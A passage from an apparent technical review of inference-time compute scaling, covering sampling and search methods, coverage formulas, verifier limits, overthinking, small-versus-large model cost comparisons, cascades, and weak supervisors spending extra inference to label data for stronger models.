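The remaining method, step-by-step search, checks a solution while the model is still writing it. It needs a process reward model, which scores individual steps. Snell and colleagues trained theirs without human labels. They had the base model complete the solution many times from a given step, and used the results to estimate how likely that step was to lead to the correct answer.

Beam search uses these scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, it works as follows:

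1. The model writes 16 different first steps.
2. The process reward model scores each one.
3. The search keeps the best four (16 divided by the beam width) and discards the rest.
4. The model writes four different next steps for each of the four, which again makes 16 partial solutions.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds. The combined scoring method then picks one of the final answers.

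Lookahead search is a variant that scores each step by having the model write up to k further steps and using the score at the end of those. This should make the scores more accurate, but it takes k + 1 times as much compute.

### Coverage

For independent attempts, we can calculate how much repetition helps. If a model has a pass rate of p on a question, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, called coverage or pass@k, is therefore

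pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 64 attempts, a question with a pass rate of 5% has a coverage of about 96%. With a pass rate of 0.05%, coverage is only about 3%, and raising it to 96% would take roughly 6,600 attempts. If the pass rate is zero, coverage stays at zero regardless of the number of attempts.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Given a large sample of attempts, they calculated the chance that k of them, picked at random, would include a right one:

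pass@k = 1 − (ways to pick k wrong attempts) / (ways to pick any k attempts)

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. That is a 300-fold improvement, but if every problem had a pass rate of 0.02%, the model would have solved about 86% of them in 10,000 attempts. The real figure is lower because a few problems account for most of the successes, and the model almost never solves the others. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts.

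*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but average coverage can rise much more slowly if a benchmark has many problems with tiny pass rates. For example, if half of the problems have a pass rate of 5% and the other half 0.05%, average coverage is about 50% after 64 attempts. Ten times as many attempts raise it only to about 64%, because almost all of the easier problems were already solved.

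In many experiments, average coverage c follows a power law:

−log(c) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large k, this happens when the density of problems with a pass rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. A small b means many problems are nearly impossible for the model, so performance improves slowly with extra attempts. Researchers can estimate b from single-attempt pass rates, which takes 100 to 10,000 times less computation than measuring the whole curve.

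Independent sampling raises the number of attempts, k, but doesn't change the chance that each attempt succeeds, p. Longer reasoning, revision and search are meant to raise p, so they might help with questions that repeated sampling alone can't solve.

### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

Even with high coverage, meaning that at least one attempt is correct on most problems, a system still has to pick out the right answer. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted problems from MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried selecting answers without an answer key, using majority votes and a reward model. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

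Voting levels off because a model's most common answer to some problems is wrong. If it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A verifier could in principle do better. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the expected answer to school-level word problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, so a good enough verifier would usually have had sound reasoning to recognize.

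As Iyengar's proof implies, more attempts cannot overcome the limit that an imperfect verifier sets. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that stopping after a few attempts may even be best. They had models write programs until one passed the original HumanEval tests, then used a larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program earned nothing.

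When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even though there was no penalty for making an attempt. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, it was best not to try at all. The exact limit varied a lot between models, because wrong programs accumulated much faster for some than for others.

Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct program and a 1% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the tests. With up to 100 attempts per task, about 13 out of 20 such tasks would end with an accepted program, and about 12 of those 13 would be wrong.

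A program that checks formal proofs avoids this problem because it does not accept invalid proofs. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs along with machine-checked proofs that the programs met their specifications. Success rates kept rising as computation increased by several orders of magnitude, with no sign of a plateau. With 16 attempts of up to 32 turns each, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of the tasks in one benchmark.

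Even here, a valid proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. In an early run, GPT-5 scored 75.1%, but many of its programs were thin wrappers around ready-made functions. The checker had judged every proof correctly, but the researchers had not managed to express everything they wanted in a form it could check. After they added a language model to reject the wrappers, the score fell to 51.9%.

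### Choosing the method by difficulty

Snell and colleagues introduced compute-optimal test-time scaling, which means choosing a method to suit the question. They compared methods within each of their five difficulty groups of MATH problems, using up to 256 generated answers per problem.

On the two easiest groups, beam search did worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. The verifier probably judged most solutions to easy problems correctly, so more searching mainly turned up the few bad solutions that it scored too highly. Some of the solutions from search ended in repetitive steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, which optimizes the verifier's scores most strongly, generally did worst for the same budget.

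On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. The model was less likely to reach a right answer unaided on these problems, so guidance along the way helped more than the occasional misleading score hurt. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

The best way to use revision also depended on difficulty. With a budget of 128 answers, the model did best on easy problems when it spent the whole budget on one chain of revisions. A first attempt at an easy problem is usually close to right and only needs repair. On harder problems, the model did better when it started several separate chains, because its first approach was more likely to be wrong.

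Snell and colleagues then chose the best method for each difficulty group using half of the test problems, and measured the results on the other half. With revisions, generating 64 answers this way did better than best-of-N with 256. With search, 16 answers nearly matched best-of-N with 64. These compute savings of up to four times don't count the considerable compute needed to estimate difficulty. With search, the savings also shrank at larger budgets when the researchers had to estimate difficulty without an answer key.

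Research on formal proofs supports part of this result. *OProver* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed budget between separate attempts and rounds of refinement, and reports that the best division depended on how likely each attempt was to succeed. On easy to moderate benchmarks, 16 rounds of refinement worked best once the budget allowed it. Gloeckle and colleagues found that the best length for an attempt was usually between 6 and 16 turns, after which it was better to start again.

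### Models trained to reason at length

Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune a model to revise its answers. Many newer models learn to reason at length during training, and often check and correct their work without further help. This may change which method is best.

Agarwal and colleagues compared methods of using test-time compute on eight open models, including six trained to reason, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They concluded that the best method depends on the model and the amount of computation available, but not on the difficulty of the question. With plenty of computation, a majority vote was best for every type of model. With little, some models did best by starting many attempts and keeping the first to finish, and others by making a single attempt.

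Widening the beam in beam search left accuracy flat or lowered it. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-235B-Instruct solved 33.3% of the problems with beam search and 83.3% with a vote among eight attempts.

Agarwal and colleagues' results challenge Snell and colleagues less than they seem to. The beam search that Agarwal and colleagues tested keeps the text to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using a verifier to score the steps. They tested neither best-of-N with a verifier nor a model fine-tuned for revision, and they split the questions into only two levels of difficulty. Their results are good evidence that voting is a sensible default without a verifier, but they do not show that difficulty is irrelevant when there is one.

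Whether Qwen3-32B did better in shorter or longer attempts depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, it was right in 75% of its shorter attempts and 63% of its longer ones. On hard questions, it was right in 22% of its shorter attempts and 45% of its longer ones. DeepSeek-R1 did better in its shorter attempts on both kinds of question. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of how they were trained, since some reinforcement learning methods favour certain lengths.

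### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model may write more when it is already failing to solve a problem, so the length of a wrong attempt may not be what made it wrong. To show that the extra reasoning itself does harm, researchers have to change its length deliberately.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested how longer reasoning affects accuracy on very simple questions. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when the researchers asked it to reason for longer. The written reasoning often included the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

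In tests by Gema and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest when the prompt contained five distractions. This happened only when the model chose how long to reason, not when the researchers set the length, so the long attempts may have been more a result of confusion than a cause of it. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. The researchers designed these questions to cause errors, and on standard arithmetic tests accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

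A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each line and made it answer. They call it harmful overthinking when a model reaches the right answer but finishes with a wrong one. Qwen3 solved 58.3% of the problems they used from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. If it had stopped the first time it reached the right answer, it would have solved 91.7%.

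The second figure is an upper limit that no real system is likely to reach, because stopping at the right moment requires knowing the answer. It is a form of coverage in which the attempts are successive points in one line of reasoning. Luck probably isn't the main explanation for the early right answers, though some may have been lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions. Caldarella and colleagues found more harmful overthinking on questions with free-form answers, where lucky guesses are less likely.

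In tests on questions with images, stopping the model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model can hold a wrong answer for several steps before correcting it, and stopping early removes that chance. The models seldom lost a right answer through faulty arithmetic. More often, they misread the image or drew a conclusion that did not follow.

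The point at which longer reasoning becomes harmful also seems to depend on difficulty. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. A fixed token limit would therefore be too high for some questions and too low for others.

### Whether the hardest questions are still out of reach

Several results from 2026 seem to contradict the finding that extra computation does little for the hardest questions. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), accuracy rose by 9.0 percentage points on hard tasks (from 8.4%), 8.5 points on medium tasks (from 53.0%), and very little on easy ones. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) grouped exam questions by how many students got them wrong, and also found that extra computation helped most on the hardest group.

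These groups were easier for the models tested on them than Snell and colleagues' hardest group was for theirs. A model that succeeds 8.4% of the time on average can already solve some of the questions, so extra computation can build on that ability. Questions that most students get wrong may also not be especially hard for a model. The newer results therefore do not show that extra computation can help a model whose pass rate is practically zero.

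The questions with such a low pass rate have changed, since newer models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reliably solve most MATH problems. Much of that progress came from better training, which raised the pass rate even without extra computation at test time.

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, studied what long reasoning adds for recent models, using 57 hard Olympiad problems that require full proofs. They gave each attempt between 200,000 and 1.6 million tokens, in blocks of 200,000. Their theory divides a proof into discovery, which means finding a workable strategy, and execution, which means turning that strategy into a complete proof. The chance of success within K blocks is

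success(K) = sum over k from 1 to K of [chance of discovery in block k × chance of finishing within K − k + 1 blocks]

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a proof strategy in each block until it finds one. It then finishes the proof in the same block half the time and in the next block otherwise. A one-block attempt therefore succeeds 10% of the time, and two separate one-block attempts have a 19% chance of at least one success. A single two-block attempt has a 28% chance (0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5), because the model can use the second block to finish a proof it began in the first. If the model always finished in the block where it found the strategy, splitting the budget would make no difference, and the coverage formula would apply to a long attempt too.

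To measure execution separately, Hasan and colleagues gave the models a correct strategy of at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight. The results of its longer unaided attempts closely matched the coverage formula. Claude Opus 4.8 benefited more from extra time to finish its proofs. Accounting for execution in the forecasts for its single long attempts cut the typical error from 7.2 to 2.9 solved attempts out of 171.

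Almost all of the difficulty GPT-5.5 had with these problems was in finding the right idea. More computation gave it more chances to find one, but how often it succeeded depended on the problem. When the success rate is very low, the model may fail even with a reasoning budget of 1.6 million tokens, though a 25-word hint can be enough for it to solve the problem.

Extra computation also does not remove the performance gap between easier and harder tasks. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to find a particular sequence in a long text. Its accuracy rose clearly as its reasoning budget grew, but at every budget it did much better on the basic task than on the harder versions. When Gloeckle and colleagues tried to verify programs, models completed a verified version of Heapsort, a sorting algorithm, using more than 350 subagents.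 For two other sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, the models verified two of the three parts but failed on the most difficult one.

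## Whether a smaller model with more inference can match a larger one

In the competition example, 69 attempts by the small model are as likely to include the right answer as one attempt by the large model. Whether they are a good substitute depends partly on what they cost, which researchers measure in several ways:

- Total computation is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. It may or may not include training.
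- Serving cost is the cost of running a trained model, in dollars or in hours on graphics processors (GPUs).
- Latency is how long the user waits.
- Memory is the space that the model's weights and working data take up on the machine.

Which model does better on a fixed budget can depend on whether the budget limits arithmetic, time or memory. Making 69 attempts takes 69 times as much arithmetic as making one. But if the attempts run in parallel, they may take only a little longer than one attempt and need little extra memory, because they all share one copy of the weights.

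A fair comparison should also count the compute used to choose among the answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 earlier studies of test-time compute. Seven of these used a model to judge answers, and five of the seven left the judging out of the compute budget.

### Trading training for inference

Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* with a model with about 14 times as many parameters, keeping total computation equal, including training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six per token because it also requires computing how to adjust each weight. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 6NT operations to train on T tokens and 2NA operations to generate A tokens of answers.

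For a model with M times as many parameters, both costs are M times as high. If the small model gets k times its usual inference, the totals are

small model: 6NT + k × 2NA

large model: M × (6NT + 2NA)

Setting the two equal and dividing by 2NA gives

k = M + 3(M − 1) / R

where R is A/T, the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens when the model answers each question once. The first term reflects the small model's lower cost per token. The second is the computation saved on training, spread over all the questions the model will answer.

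| Ratio of inference to training tokens (R) | Inference multiplier for a model 14 times smaller (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

R is high for a popular product that generates far more text than it was trained on, and low for a model used mainly to produce data for its own further training. The more a model will be used, the less the savings from training a smaller one matter, and k falls towards M.

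The small model with extra inference generally won on easy and medium questions or when R was low, while the larger model generally won on the hardest questions or when R was high. The coverage formula suggests that extra attempts help less on the hardest questions because the small model's pass rate is too low. If its pass rate on a question is 5%, 16 attempts include a right answer 56% of the time. If the pass rate is 0.05%, even 258 attempts do so only 12% of the time.

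The comparison favoured the small model in one important way, because the large model answered only once. If the large model makes j attempts at each question, the same derivation gives

k = jM + 3(M − 1) / R

If the large model makes eight attempts and R is 0.16, the small model can make about 356. That is 44 for each attempt by the large model, compared with 258 when the large model makes only one, because the compute saved on training doesn't grow with the number of attempts. If the large model has a 50% pass rate, its eight attempts also almost always include a right answer.

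Snell and colleagues also assumed that both models train on the same amount of text. This probably put the small model at a disadvantage, because a developer who plans to sample many answers could train it for longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes model size, training tokens and number of samples together under a single budget. Across eight tasks, the best choice was to train on far more text than is usual for a model of that size, and models trained this way confirmed the prediction. However, the analysis measures coverage, so it leaves out the problem of picking the right answer.

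### A 1B model against a 405B model

Liu and colleagues reported that small models could match much larger ones on mathematics. They tested Llama and Qwen models on 500 MATH problems and the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The small models used best-of-N or step-by-step search, guided by a process reward model, while the 405B Llama model answered each question once.

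| Model | Inference | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | One answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Best method found | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Best method found, budget of 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Best method found | 75.6% | 30.0% |

The 1B model's improvement is impressive, since it scored only 26.0% on MATH with a single answer. But it beat the 405B model by only four problems out of 500, using a budget of 512. On the harder exam, it solved three problems with that budget, while the 405B model solved seven. The evidence is stronger for the 3B model, which beat the 405B model on both tests, though by only two problems on the exam.

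The small models also used verifiers that were often larger. Liu and colleagues tried verifiers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% on MATH with a 72B verifier and 88.0% with a 7B one. With some of the less capable verifiers, search did worse than a plain majority vote. The results therefore show what a small solver can do with a good verifier, which may itself be a large model.

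Liu and colleagues seem to leave the verifier out of their count of inference computation. They report 3.07 × 10^17 operations for the 3B model and 4.25 × 10^17 for the 405B model. At two operations per parameter per token, the first figure corresponds to about 51 million generated tokens. A 7B verifier that read each of those tokens once would add about 7.2 × 10^17 operations, bringing the small model's total to more than twice the large model's.

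Liu and colleagues also report that small models reduced total computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Nearly all of that total is training, because the calculation includes all the computation used to train each model but only the inference needed for a benchmark. This corresponds to an R close to zero in the formula from Snell and colleagues. In practice, a 405B model would be trained to answer far more than a few hundred questions.

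A 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on the exam with extra inference, compared with 79.8% for a single answer from the full 671B model. But the 7B model had learned to reason from 800,000 examples written by the full model, so a larger model had to exist first.

With extra inference, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH rose from 76.8% to 91.0%, well above the 83.8% that Qwen2.5-72B scored with one answer. When the 72B model also got extra inference, it scored 91.8%. The smaller model was no longer ahead, but the gap between the two had shrunk from 7.0 points to 0.8. Since both scores were above 90%, the larger model had little room to show an advantage.

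### Parallel attempts on local hardware

Counting operations can make repeated attempts look more expensive than they are. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, explain why. To generate a token, a processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory and then do a little arithmetic with each one. When a model writes a single answer, fetching the weights takes most of the time. If it writes several answers in parallel, each fetch can serve all of them. A simple estimate of the time per step is

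time = the larger of (size of weights / memory speed) and (2 × parameters × attempts / arithmetic speed)

Generating more answers in parallel takes roughly the same time until the arithmetic takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory. With 16-bit weights, this happens at about 153 parallel attempts on Nvidia's A100 processor and about 290 on its newer B200. These estimates ignore several sources of delay, such as waiting for the longest answer to finish. The processor has the most spare capacity when one person is using it, since a busy data centre can use that capacity to serve other customers.

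Galanti and colleagues gave three Qwen2.5-Coder models eight attempts at each programming task. The system ran the programs on visible tests and, from those that passed, chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. Hidden tests then determined whether it was correct.

| Model and attempts | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
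| 3B, eight attempts | 74.2% | 87.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| 7B, eight attempts | 77.8% | 89.4% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| 14B, eight attempts | 79.4% | 89.5% | 33.9% | 66.3% |
| 32B, one attempt | 77.9% | 85.1% | 27.1% | 56.6% |

The 7B model essentially tied with the 32B model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench and beat it on the other two benchmarks. On a B200 GPU, the smaller model ran 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast, used less energy, and needed less than a quarter of the memory for its weights and working data. This is good evidence that a smaller model can be the better choice when memory is limited and tests are available.

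However, the 32B model had only one attempt, and the table suggests that larger models gain from retrying too. With eight attempts each, the 14B model beat the 7B model on every benchmark. Its lead was only 0.1 points on HumanEval+, where both did well, but 6.4 points on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the four.

Tests aren't always available, and having the model write its own adds another source of error. Galanti and colleagues found that model-written tests still recovered a lot of accuracy. On BigCodeBench, the main limitation was that these tests often failed to separate right programs from wrong ones. On LiveCodeBench, the model also never wrote a correct program for many problems, even with many samples.

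### When there is no test to run

The small model did much worse in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, which compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro. The paper estimated the computing resources used from both arithmetic and the time needed to move weights from memory. The small model used majority votes, revision, debates between copies of itself, and a mixture of agents, in which several copies propose answers and later copies combine them.

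Every version of the 8B system scored below 53%, while the 70B model scored 64.3% with a single line of reasoning. The 8B systems that used the most inference also cost more than the 70B model's single answer. At equal cost, the best 8B system was about 13% less accurate than the 70B model.

One likely reason is that MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge as well as reasoning, and none of these methods can check an answer against anything outside the model. If all the copies lack the same fact, they can vote or debate at length without finding it. The models also used weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have harmed the smaller model more.

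The paper also tested mixed teams. When 8B models proposed answers and a 70B model combined them at the end, accuracy was 52.9%, barely above the 51.2% of an all-8B team. The stronger model evidently could not make up for poor proposals. When 70B models proposed answers and an 8B model combined them, accuracy was 69.6%.

A small model can also find the right answer but fail to select it. Yang and colleagues had five inexpensive models each produce three candidate answers and then choose one. On 100 programming tasks, GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the 33 tasks where it failed to submit a correct program it had written, the model did not return a valid choice. Submitting its first non-empty program in such cases raised the score to 78, and using the public test examples to choose raised it to 87.

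This was partly a software problem and partly one of judgment. On 60 mathematics problems, Qwen3-Next-80B found a right answer to 38 but submitted it for only 30, choosing a wrong answer for the other eight. A single attempt had solved 31. In this case, extra inference helped the model find more right answers but did not increase the number it submitted.

### Comparisons in dollars

Yang and colleagues also compared the five models with Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable and expensive model, which made one attempt at each task. They counted the cost of every call, including those used to select or criticize answers. Budgets for extra inference went up to four times the limit for a single attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the inexpensive models, and the table gives its success rate and average cost per task.

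| Type of task | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra inference | Opus, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 | 95.0%, $0.103 |
| Programming | 99.0%, $0.013 | 99.0%, $0.027 | 93.0%, $0.028 |
| Tasks in simulated apps | 48.7%, $0.020 | 51.2%, $0.020 | 92.5%, $0.097 |
| Command-line tasks | 10.0%, $0.307 | 10.0%, $0.363 | 43.3%, $1.930 |

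On mathematics, extra inference closed about half of the gap but made Flash more expensive than Opus. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half as much, the same result would cost $0.088, slightly less than Opus. On programming, Flash was already more accurate and cheaper without extra inference. Its lead may not reflect a difference in ability, because Opus also reached 99% once the researchers installed a software library that some of its programs needed.

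The agent tasks were much less favourable to the cheaper models. An agent's actions change its surroundings, so it can't always start again after a bad attempt. The parallel methods therefore drafted several plans but carried out only one. Having Flash review its work after every two steps reduced its successes on the app tasks from 78 to 55 out of 160. Some of the other models often failed to produce a valid plan or choice, so these results don't show how well planning would work if the procedure ran properly.

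A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per task. GLM-5 cost less than a fifth as much as Opus per output token, but it used so many more tokens that an attempt at a mathematics problem cost an average of $0.175, compared with $0.103 for Opus. Only 65.0% of GLM-5's attempts were correct.

These results cover only modest amounts of extra inference, since no budget exceeded four times the limit for a single attempt. Opus led on everything except programming, even without extra inference.

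### Where the smaller model falls behind

Average scores can hide large differences between easy and hard tasks. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Human annotators had estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to solve each one. The table compares GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) with GLM-4.7 (355 billion). Each agent made one attempt at each problem.

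| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | 30B agent | 355B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Over an hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

If every task in a group were equally hard for the small agent, we estimate that two attempts at each easy task would include a solution more often than one attempt by the large agent. Medium tasks would take three attempts, and hard ones about 20.

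The figure for hard tasks is probably much too low. The small agent solved only one of the 45, and it may have almost no chance on most of the others, in which case 20 attempts would achieve little. The estimate also assumes that something can recognize the successful attempt. The human time estimates are only a rough guide to what is hard for a model, but here they separated the two agents clearly.

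The same pattern appears when the extra inference is longer reasoning. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy and computation of 19 open models that answered each question once. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, while using less computation overall. The comparison mixed newer reasoning models with older ones, so better training may explain part of the result.

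Beyond a certain point, which came later on harder benchmarks, more computation brought little improvement. Prucs and colleagues also found that 97% of the models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. A small model is therefore likely to use the most computation on the questions it can't solve.

The number of parameters is not always a good measure of the resources a model needs, either. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs as much memory as a large model but only as much computation as a smaller one. In the same tests, these models generally gave the best accuracy for a given amount of computation. Whether such a model counts as "small" depends on whether memory or computation is the main constraint.

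Higher reasoning effort does not always help larger models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models at several effort settings. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks at extra high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Each agent task had only one run per setting, so chance may explain these reversals. The increase in cost is clearer, since on tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

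### Starting small and escalating

A developer doesn't have to use the same model for every task. In a cascade, a small model tries first, and a larger one takes over only if the first attempt fails a check. If the check accepts a share a of the small model's attempts, the average cost is

cost = small model's cost + (1 − a) × large model's cost

A cascade tries the small model first and uses the large model only if a check rejects the attempt. This saves money if the small model's cost per attempt, divided by the large model's, is less than the fraction of attempts the check accepts. For example, if the small model costs a tenth as much and the check accepts 62% of its attempts, the cascade costs 48% as much as always using the large model. If the check accepts only 2%, the cascade costs 108% as much, because nearly every task needs both models.

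Zhou and colleagues simulated a cascade using recorded runs of their two agents. The cascade used 33.5% fewer GPU-hours on easy tasks and 16.4% fewer overall. It also solved slightly more tasks than the large agent alone (73.4% against 71.2%), because each task could be attempted twice. However, the average time per task rose from 41.6 minutes to 84.5, because the large agent started from the beginning whenever the small one failed.

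Knowing the difficulty in advance would have helped little. When the simulation sent the hard tasks straight to the large agent, the saving rose only from 16.4% to 17.9%. Hard tasks made up less than a tenth of the benchmark, so this avoided few wasted attempts.

Escalating from low to high reasoning effort within one model can also work. Sun and colleagues started each model at its lowest reasoning setting and retried at the highest only after a failure. For every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, success rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost fell by 17.4%, though four of the eight models became more expensive on this benchmark. Letting the models choose an effort level from the task description had no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

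Both studies decided when to escalate by using the benchmark's own tests or answers, which a developer would not normally have. An imperfect check would accept some of the small model's wrong answers instead of escalating them to the large one. Suppose the check accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. On the medium software tasks, where the small agent succeeds 36% of the time, about 16% of its accepted solutions would be wrong. On the hard tasks, where it succeeds 2% of the time, about 84% would be wrong.

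If the two agents' successes were unrelated, a cascade with this check would solve about 74% of the medium tasks, compared with 68% for the large agent alone. On the hard tasks, it would solve about 34%, compared with 36%.

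## Giving the weaker supervisor more computation

A cascade can hand a hard task to a larger model, but a weak supervisor can't, because the larger model is the one it has to supervise. It could use more computation instead. The case for this has four steps:

1. How hard a task is depends on the model attempting it.
2. Extra inference makes some tasks easier for a weaker model.
3. A supervisor labels a task better when the task is easier for it.
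4. A weaker supervisor with enough inference can therefore usefully supervise a stronger model.

### How well the steps hold

A task's difficulty depends on the model, but the same tasks tend to be hard for models of very different ability. A much weaker supervisor will therefore start with an advantage on few tasks.

Extra inference helps a weaker supervisor if it sometimes succeeds and something can identify its successes. This makes the argument for extra inference almost circular, because the supervisor would need a good verifier to become one. A program that runs tests or checks formal proofs would identify the successes, but developers could then use it to check the stronger model directly. Majority voting needs no verifier, but it works only where the supervisor's most common verdict is right.

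Voting may also help less in training than its effect on the supervisor's accuracy suggests. Suppose a supervisor gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 questions. On 70 of them, each verdict has a 60% chance of being right, and on the other 30 it has a 40% chance. The supervisor gets about 54 questions right with one verdict per question and about 69 with a majority vote among 101 verdicts, but nearly all the remaining mistakes are on the 30 questions where its verdicts are usually wrong. Voting removes random mistakes, which a student can often average out without it, but leaves the consistent mistakes that a student is more likely to learn.

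A supervisor that finds a task easier doesn't always judge it better. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the link between solving and checking ability was clearest on problems of medium difficulty. But those tests compared different models, and a model that solves more problems because it is larger may not judge the same way as one that solves more because it thinks for longer.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing this with two Qwen3 checkers, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that reasoned at length before each verdict. As problems got easier, they accepted more of the right answers, as ordinary checkers did, and also rejected more of the wrong ones, which ordinary checkers did not consistently do. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help a checker find errors in problems it can handle, though errors from stronger solvers remained harder to catch. Both checkers came from one model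 family. The experiment also did not vary how long they reasoned, so it doesn't show how much extra reasoning a given improvement would take.

### When the student thinks longer too

The stronger model can also use extra computation, which could leave the gap between the two models as wide as before. But the developer sets both models' budgets during training and needs to produce each label only once, so the supervisor can use much more computation per example than the stronger model will in everyday use. For example, collecting 1,000 verdicts from the supervisor on each of 10,000 training examples takes 10 million verdicts, while letting the stronger model make 1,000 attempts at each of a billion user requests would take a trillion attempts.

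The student can also improve by training on labels that are no better than what it could produce with unlimited time, as long as they are accurate enough and have few enough consistent errors.

This reply is weaker when the supervisor has to check a model in use, because the total computation used for checking then grows with every request. A student that reviews its own work may also remove the contradictions and arithmetic slips that a weak checker finds most easily.

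### Training data from a weaker model

A weaker model can also spend extra computation on writing solutions for a stronger one to imitate. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should generate training data with a strong model or a weaker one. If both models write solutions of about the same length, equal computation gives

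weak model's solutions = strong model's solutions × (strong model's parameters / weak model's parameters)

Gemma2-27B is three times the size of Gemma2-9B, so the 9B model can write three solutions for every one from the 27B model. Bansal and colleagues had both models solve problems from MATH, discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, and fine-tuned three students on the rest. The table shows the relative advantage of the 9B model's data. (A relative gain of 5% on an accuracy of 40% is 2 percentage points.)

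| Measure | 3 solutions against 1 | 30 solutions against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 11% | 6% |
| Different correct solutions per problem | 86% | 125% |
| Accuracy of Gemma-7B after training | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-9B after training | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-27B after training | 5.8% | 4.3% |

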